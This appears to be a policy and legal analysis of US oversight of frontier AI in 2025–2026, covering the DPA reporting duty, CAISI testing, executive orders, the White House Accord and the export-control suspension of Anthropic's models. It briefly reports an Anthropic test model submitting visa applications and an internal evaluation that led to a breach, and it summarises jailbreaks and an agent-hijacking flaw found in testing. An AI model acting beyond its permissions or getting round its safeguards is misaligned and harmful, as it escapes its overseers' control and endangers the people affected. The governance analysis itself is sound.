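BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Since Commerce never published the reports it received, outsiders can't judge whether they were useful.

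### Was the reporting duty lawful?

No court ruled on the reporting duty before Trump revoked it. Mehra argues that section 4.2 exceeded the President's authority because the DPA exists to secure the supply of things the country needs for its defence, such as weapons in the Korean War or ventilators during the pandemic, whereas section 4.2 only gathered information. Mehra also objects that Biden's order addressed speculative threats, along with social problems such as discrimination and job losses that have no direct connection to national security. Other critics said that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considers both that objection and the claim that the DPA is about production and not restriction legally dubious.

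The emergency objection fails because Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and the passage of the Act that Mehra quotes on defence requirements expressly includes "peacetime". The objection about social problems is also weak. Mehra takes the language about discrimination and jobs from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which introduce more than a hundred pages of instructions on many subjects. Section 4.2 itself focused on weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control.

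The argument about production is more difficult and also depends on the text. A duty to report doesn't restrict what a company may build, and section 705 applies to "any person", not only to makers of physical goods. But the President can use it only to collect information that helps him administer the Act or assess industry's ability to support defence. BIS argued in its proposed rule that makers of military equipment were building these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable. That is a good reason to ask about computing clusters and the theft of weights. It is a weaker reason to ask about tests of whether a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen, although officials might connect such tests to emergency preparedness.

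The remaining objections are about past practice. LawAI calls section 4.2 unusual because earlier surveys recorded an industry at one point in time, whereas the order demanded information indefinitely. But section 705 mentions both "reports" and "the keeping of such records", which suggests that Congress expected some duties to continue. LawAI also notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush criticised the use of section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime, saying that this would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Bush's remark doesn't bind a court, and it would count against ordinary BIS surveys as much as against Biden's order.

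Presidents have used the rest of the Act broadly. In 2022 Biden used it to speed up deliveries of ingredients for baby formula, which Mehra considers another misuse. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties. This record makes it harder to argue that presidents have always understood the Act as a limited wartime measure, though a judge could also see it as a reason to start enforcing limits.

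On balance, the government has the stronger case on the text, at least for questions about training runs, computing clusters and security. Its weakest point is the indefinite duration, which it could fix by setting an end date and justifying each renewal.

### How an administration could revive the duty

A president could revive the duty without Congress for as long as section 705 remains in force. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to use section 705 on AI developers but left the power in place. According to Levin, Executive Order 13603 of 2012 still delegated that power to Commerce in June 2025. Presidents can change such delegations by order. Trump, for example, gave the Secretaries of the Interior and Energy independent authority over some of the DPA's energy powers, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)*.

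The fastest option would be a mandatory survey. BIS would define its purpose, explain the connection to national defence, and send questions to named developers. If it asked fewer than ten companies, it could normally avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act's clearance process. A single survey would also resemble what BIS has done for decades, so it would be harder to challenge than section 4.2 was.

A standing reporting duty would take longer, because BIS would have to write a regulation. The DPA normally requires at least 30 days for public comment, and BIS would then have to consider the responses and publish a final rule. BIS could start from the 2024 draft, but it would have to decide whether 10²⁶ operations was still the right threshold and whether to add questions about internal deployment and incidents. It would also have to show that the government lacked adequate data. A developer that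 already shares test results voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might dispute this, though BIS could reply that the developer is free to stop sharing them.

If Congress let section 705 lapse, officials could no longer use it as the legal basis for a survey or a regulation. They would then need another statute, such as the one that lets the Federal Trade Commission demand information from companies.

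## What can voluntary testing and commitments achieve?

Voluntary agreements have let US officials test unreleased models from five of the largest AI developers, although no statute clearly gives them the right to. The tests have helped developers find and fix flaws. But the agreements give officials no way to stop a developer that refuses to take part or that releases a model despite a worrying result.

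### How CAISI tests a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

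Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. A public chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so testing it mainly measures how well the refusals work. Without the safeguards, testers can see what help someone could get from the model after stealing its weights or getting around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which helps when the test questions contain secrets. After testing, the developer decides what to change.

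CAISI mainly examines whether a model could help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Loss of control is not on that list, though testing hacking skill gives some idea of the damage an uncontrolled model could do.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It appears to have published detailed results for only a small share. In December 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The two institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time. The testing has also led to fixes. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for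 its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

A developer that refuses to sign faces no legal penalty. The arrangement has no statutory basis and gives the government no power to block a release, as The Next Web points out. Meta was not among the five companies in May, and *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) described officials pressing it to take part in June. CAISI can still test a model after release. It did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights were already available for anyone to download. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with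 8% for the American models.

A researcher at Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI also has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House began to consider a more formal review after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The law firm Ropes & Gray sets out how its review process works:

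1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, had 60 days to design classified tests of hacking skill. These tests are the "benchmarks". The group also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.
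3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so a power company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can.

The signed order allows up to 30 days of access, ending when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the NSA's director consults.

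Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't train their models to pass them. But a developer also may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, and outside scientists can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmarks also measure only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would fall outside the definition, so the government would depend on CAISI's separate agreements to test it.

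Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't remove their statutory powers, and ten days later the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

### The framework that followed

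The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Officials did not let them copy or photograph the document.

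Companies may choose whether to take part. There is no public list of participants, and outsiders can't tell which companies at the briefing have joined or submitted a model. Some developers were already cooperating before August. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a model specialised in cybersecurity.

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no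 single office in charge.

The framework excludes open-weight models, even though review before release is most valuable for them. It also does little about leading Chinese models. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports, citing one source, that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which matters much less to a developer in Beijing.

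Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing at that stage is more realistic because late changes can alter what a model does. But it leaves out models that a company is still training or using internally, such as the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach. The framework presented in August also had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

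The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. ARI, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime". Both objections have some merit, because a company that doesn't know the rules can't easily prepare for them, and the public can't tell whether officials apply them consistently.

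### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord is one page long and asks for four layers of protection:

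- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for biological and chemical threats and for unintended access to computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from both.

Controls during training are an improvement on the August framework because they apply before a model is ready for release. But the company chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports. The Accord also doesn't specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different quality, and outsiders couldn't compare them.

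On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

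The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) explains that the Force asked the President's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third subject could bring loss of control into federal policy more directly than the June order did. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

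The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This would help with the fifth task of oversight, responding to incidents, but the leaders cited no law requiring such reports and no penalty for withholding them. Their warning matters mainly because they have other powers, such as the power of Ferguson's agency to investigate companies.

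On 3 December officials met the six signatories and announced dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have convened its board committee.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. The order of the steps is a little odd, however, because the auditor could arrive a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. This may not matter if the auditor helps improve the standards, but helping to write them would make the auditor less independent when judging the results.

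### Do voluntary schemes become binding?

Voluntary schemes can become binding in practice if staying out puts a company at a disadvantage. Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation in the June framework could turn it into a de facto standard of care, meaning the level of caution that customers, investors and perhaps courts expect from a responsible company. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. If six developers hire auditors and a seventh doesn't, the seventh may struggle to argue after an accident that it took reasonable care.

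There is decent evidence that pressure gets companies to join. CAISI had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026. Meta was not among the five, but it attended the August briefing and signed the Accord after officials pressed it. Voluntary commitments have also become legal requirements before. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained commitments from leading developers to test their models and share information about risks. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 turned part of these commitments into a reporting requirement, though it was short-lived.

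The evidence that companies keep their promises is weaker. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for securing model weights. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the 17% score probably understates what they do. Even so, the public could not verify one of the most important promises.

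Developers have also changed their own commitments when these became inconvenient:

| Developer | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2025 | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report and published one weeks later, though in 2023 it had promised reports for significant new releases. It described the initial release as experimental. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change. |
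| Anthropic | May 2025 | Stopped promising that its security standard for more dangerous models would protect weights from sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. |

The timing of Anthropic's change and the wording of OpenAI's suggest that commercial pressure played a part, although a company may also change a rule because it was badly designed, which isn't a retreat from safety. ARI's finding that all three leading developers have retreated from their promises or found ways round them also supports this. But Anthropic held Mythos back from the public in April 2026, when no law required it to. Voluntary restraint seems to work best when the danger is concrete and the company can still offer the model to selected customers.

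State law has made some voluntary commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can penalise those that don't. But a developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

On balance, political pressure is better at getting companies to make commitments than at preventing them from weakening those commitments later. A company that fears falling behind its rivals can argue that its restraint achieves nothing, because another developer will build the dangerous model anyway. A joint agreement would address that concern, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law.

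### Could developers legally agree to slow down?

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to pace their work on new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm says the AI Responsibility Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards could also raise antitrust concerns.

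The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone injured by such an agreement can sue for three times the loss. Courts often accept joint technical standards, so a shared method for testing models would carry fairly little legal risk. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy, and a safety motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a delay by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would have to show how their case differs.

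Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way round this problem. It lets companies make voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims if the government follows a set procedure:

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
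2. If an official is acting for the President, the Attorney General must approve the talks after consulting the chair of the FTC. The government supervises the meetings and keeps records.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The government publishes the Attorney General's finding. The agreement can then run for up to five years, after which officials can renew it.

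The defence protects only companies that follow the agreement's terms. Unlike section 705, section 708 is permanent, so it would remain in force if Congress let most of the Act expire.

Suppose the leading developers agreed not to start training runs above a certain size until outside testers had approved their containment. The government could plausibly connect this to national defence, since the Act covers critical infrastructure, which an escaped model could attack. The third step would be harder, because the Attorney General would have to explain why a shared containment standard, with no limit on the size or speed of training, would not be enough. Officials might also believe that slower American progress would weaken the country's defence by helping China. Even an approved agreement would bind only the companies that joined.

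Government agencies have used section 708 for other purposes. The Maritime Administration has a long-standing agreement under which shipping companies provide vessels to the military in a crisis, and in 2020 FEMA sponsored one on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. Both agreements were meant to increase the supply of something the country needed, so using section 708 to slow an industry down would be new.

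The government does not appear to have used section 708 for AI. Trump's signature on the Accord would not activate the defence without the required findings, and a later agreement could not protect talks that companies had already held on their own. The administration seems unlikely to sponsor an agreement on pace soon. Trump has dismissed the concerns behind Amodei's call and created the Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI.

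## Can a government stop the release of a model?

The US government stopped the release of two new Anthropic models in June 2026, three days after they came out. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The government relied on export-control law, which governs what leaves the country and which foreigners may receive it. That law lets officials restrict a model very quickly, but it is doubtful whether it covers people who only use a model over the internet.

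### How export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology means information, such as a blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that a company has no duties under the regulations if its item and activity both fall outside them. Disputes about new technologies therefore often begin with whether there is an item.

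An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as an American company emailing an unpublished chip design to its office in Paris. If the Paris office forwards the design to Seoul, that is a re-export, and if it gives the design to another French company, that is an in-country transfer. US law can require a licence for each step.

Showing the design to a French engineer in the company's San Francisco office also counts as an export to France under the regulations, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers the release of technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. Letting the engineer run a finished program without seeing its code is not a deemed export.

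Published software and technology are generally exempt from export controls. Software counts as published when it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, for example as a free download. Requiring a licence to send a file to one foreigner achieves very little once anyone in the world can get it, and requiring a licence to publish it would raise free-speech problems.

This exemption makes export control weakest for open-weight models. Published weights would normally be outside the regulations, and officials probably could not use a licence requirement to prevent publication. But BIS can write exceptions. It controls certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone has posted them online, and it could try to do the same for dangerous model weights.

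BIS can also skip rulemaking and send one company an is-informed letter. Several provisions of the EAR allow these letters, each for a particular danger, such as weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce does not publish the letters and that they often come before wider public restrictions. When BIS restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, according to National Law Review. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) finds that BIS is using these letters more often.

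A company that receives a letter can still apply for a licence, but BIS may refuse it. Wilfully violating the licence requirement can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, far more than the penalty for refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against dangerous uses, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

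The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

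At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company "until further notice" to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement also covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details of the evidence.

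Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Its other models remained available.

### Two accounts of the safeguard weakness

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

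*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as presented by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said the weakness was serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It later compared Fable 5 with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce the code for the one exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

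Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence on the dispute, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. If a much weaker model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker. The comparison is less useful for judging what a more persistent attacker might have achieved with Fable 5 by developing the technique further. Commerce released no technical assessment with its order, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had found something worse.

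Some reports suggested another motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account had only one source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

### How the models came back

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as for Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 American institutions gained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the requirement again, and the restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place.

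On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to supply computing power for government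 tests.

These promises are not licence conditions, because the licence requirement ended on the same day. Anthropic would face no penalty under the export rules for breaking one, though Commerce could send another letter.

| Date in 2026 | Licence requirement | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Open to the public | Small group of partners |
| 12 June | Both models, for all foreign persons | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
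| 26 June | Approved organisations exempt for Mythos 5 | Off for everyone | Return to approved US organisations begins |
| 30 June | None | Still off | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | None | Open to the public again | Approved US organisations, with other partners waiting |

Sources differ on when Mythos 5 became fully available, mainly because some confuse legal permission with actual access. Only Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, although McCann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that both models did. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it had restored the model only to the approved US organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners.

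Later in July, National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced when the remaining partners regained access. It never released Mythos 5 to the public, and in late November it still restricted the newest version to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown officials what the new models could do, and the officials had asked it to start with a small group. In a statement quoted in a legal analysis by Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the company called the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's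 chief executive, said he did not like the idea of the government picking customers.

OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But two weeks earlier the same government had issued an order that took the best models of OpenAI's main rival offline, so the request carried an obvious threat even if nobody stated it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was more explicit at a House hearing on 14 July. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the June executive order's process (S&P Global, 2026). That order disclaims any mandatory licensing. On Kessler's account, much of the pressure to follow its voluntary process comes from a power outside the order.

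At the same hearing, Kessler said that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their sign-off. BIS can therefore act quickly, and it needed less formal agreement within the government to restrict two models worldwide than it would have needed to license a single foreign customer to use them.

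Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. On technical questions, a CAISI assessment could partly make up for the missing review, but it would not cover whether the order had a sound legal basis or how it would affect allies.

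### Did the law cover these models?

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress expected letters of this kind.

But the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must also consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had complied with these requirements (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos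 5”*, 2026).

The government has a partial answer in a 2018 notice, in which BIS asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But BIS was asking which kinds of AI the government should identify, and the notice did not identify anything like Fable 5. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, presumably meaning interim controls by letter, since BIS had already written ordinary rules under the same section.

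The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which does not require any earlier identification. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports of any item under the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

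A model that is very good at hacking would interest Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which the regulation names. But Lutnick's order also covered a hospital in London and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Officials could argue that anyone abroad might pass their access on to a hostile intelligence service. If that argument justifies a worldwide licence requirement, however, the regulation's list of countries limits very little. Mayer Brown considers this use of the section unprecedented.

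Both grounds also depend on what Commerce was controlling. Lutnick's order covered exports of "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean the weights, certain outputs, or any use of the running model. The table compares these readings.

| What Commerce controlled | Would it affect ordinary foreign users? | ECRA section 4817(b)(1) | EAR section 744.22(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, because they never receive them | Good fit if the government had identified the technology | Good fit for risky transfers, poor fit for a worldwide rule |
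| Certain outputs | Only when an answer contains controlled information | Possible, but officials would need to identify the information | Possible for dangerous answers, weak for harmless ones |
| Any use of the running model | Yes | Weak, because remote use may not be an export | Weak for the same reason |

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an item, because a company can copy them and send them abroad like any other file. A 2025 rule listed some weights as controlled technology, though the Trump administration has not enforced it. But a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could have kept its public service running. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might have excluded researchers Anthropic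 needed to fix the safeguards.

The argument about outputs starts from the definition of technology. If information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool is technology, then a model that gives such information to a user in Moscow might be exporting it, even though the model itself never leaves America. The argument applies only to certain answers, and not, for example, to a translated poem. To justify a complete ban, the government would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about that. The argument also fails for already published details of software flaws, because published information is generally exempt.

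Commerce seems to have intended to control any use of the running model, which is the only kind of control that explains why Anthropic had to close its service. In his second letter, Lutnick wrote of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. Yet BIS had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS still had those opinions on its website when it restricted Anthropic's models. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but it is odd to do so in a private letter to one company.

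The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is further evidence against this reading. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the EAR. If BIS already had that power, the House would have had little reason to pass the bill.

This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter, so it could not have changed his authority. If Congress enacted it, Commerce would still have to show that a running model is an item under the EAR, or that using the model amounts to accessing an item.

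Commerce had a fairly good case for controlling transfers of the weights to risky recipients and a poor one for controlling every foreigner's use of the models. Anthropic obeyed the broader restriction anyway. A company facing possible criminal charges has good reason to comply before contesting an order, so an order with a doubtful legal basis can still take a model offline. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada did sue, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's statutory authority.

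### A fast power with no published standard

The is-informed letter is the fastest tool the US government has used on a frontier developer for the fourth task of oversight, stopping a dangerous activity. Section 744.22(b) does not require officials to wait until a model is public, so they could send a letter before release if they knew enough about the model.

But developers can't tell in advance what would lead to a letter. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission. Commerce had not publicly answered any of these questions when it imposed the controls. Fortune reports that when Commerce lifted them, Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but another developer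 could not design a test from that statement.

The missing standard matters because safeguards are never perfect. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and it argued that recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
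- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does an attacker need to do to use it?
- How easily can other people discover it?

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question because other models could do the same thing. The government might disagree about the score, but with a shared scale both could at least see where they disagreed. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal approach, in which BIS would publish technical criteria in the EAR category for newly controlled items. Every developer could then see which capabilities concerned the government.

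A published standard would also make it easier to tell whether officials were treating companies equally. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, and the administration lifted it within three weeks. But without published criteria, Commerce could not easily show that it would have treated another developer the same way.

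A more basic limitation is the order's focus on foreigners. Export control can protect a country from foreign spies, but a criminal or terrorist who is a US citizen can do just as much damage with a dangerous model. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. If developers can verify nationality in the future, they could comply with the next letter while leaving the model available to everyone in the United States who isn't a foreign person.

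The order cut off people the US government would presumably want to help. Allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Attackers abroad could still use Kimi K2.7 and other Chinese models, which US export licences do not control.

The order also did not restrict what Anthropic's American employees could do with the models inside the company. A developer under such an order could still train a model, test it and use it for research, as long as foreign staff had no access to it. The July breach of Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and a licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running that evaluation.

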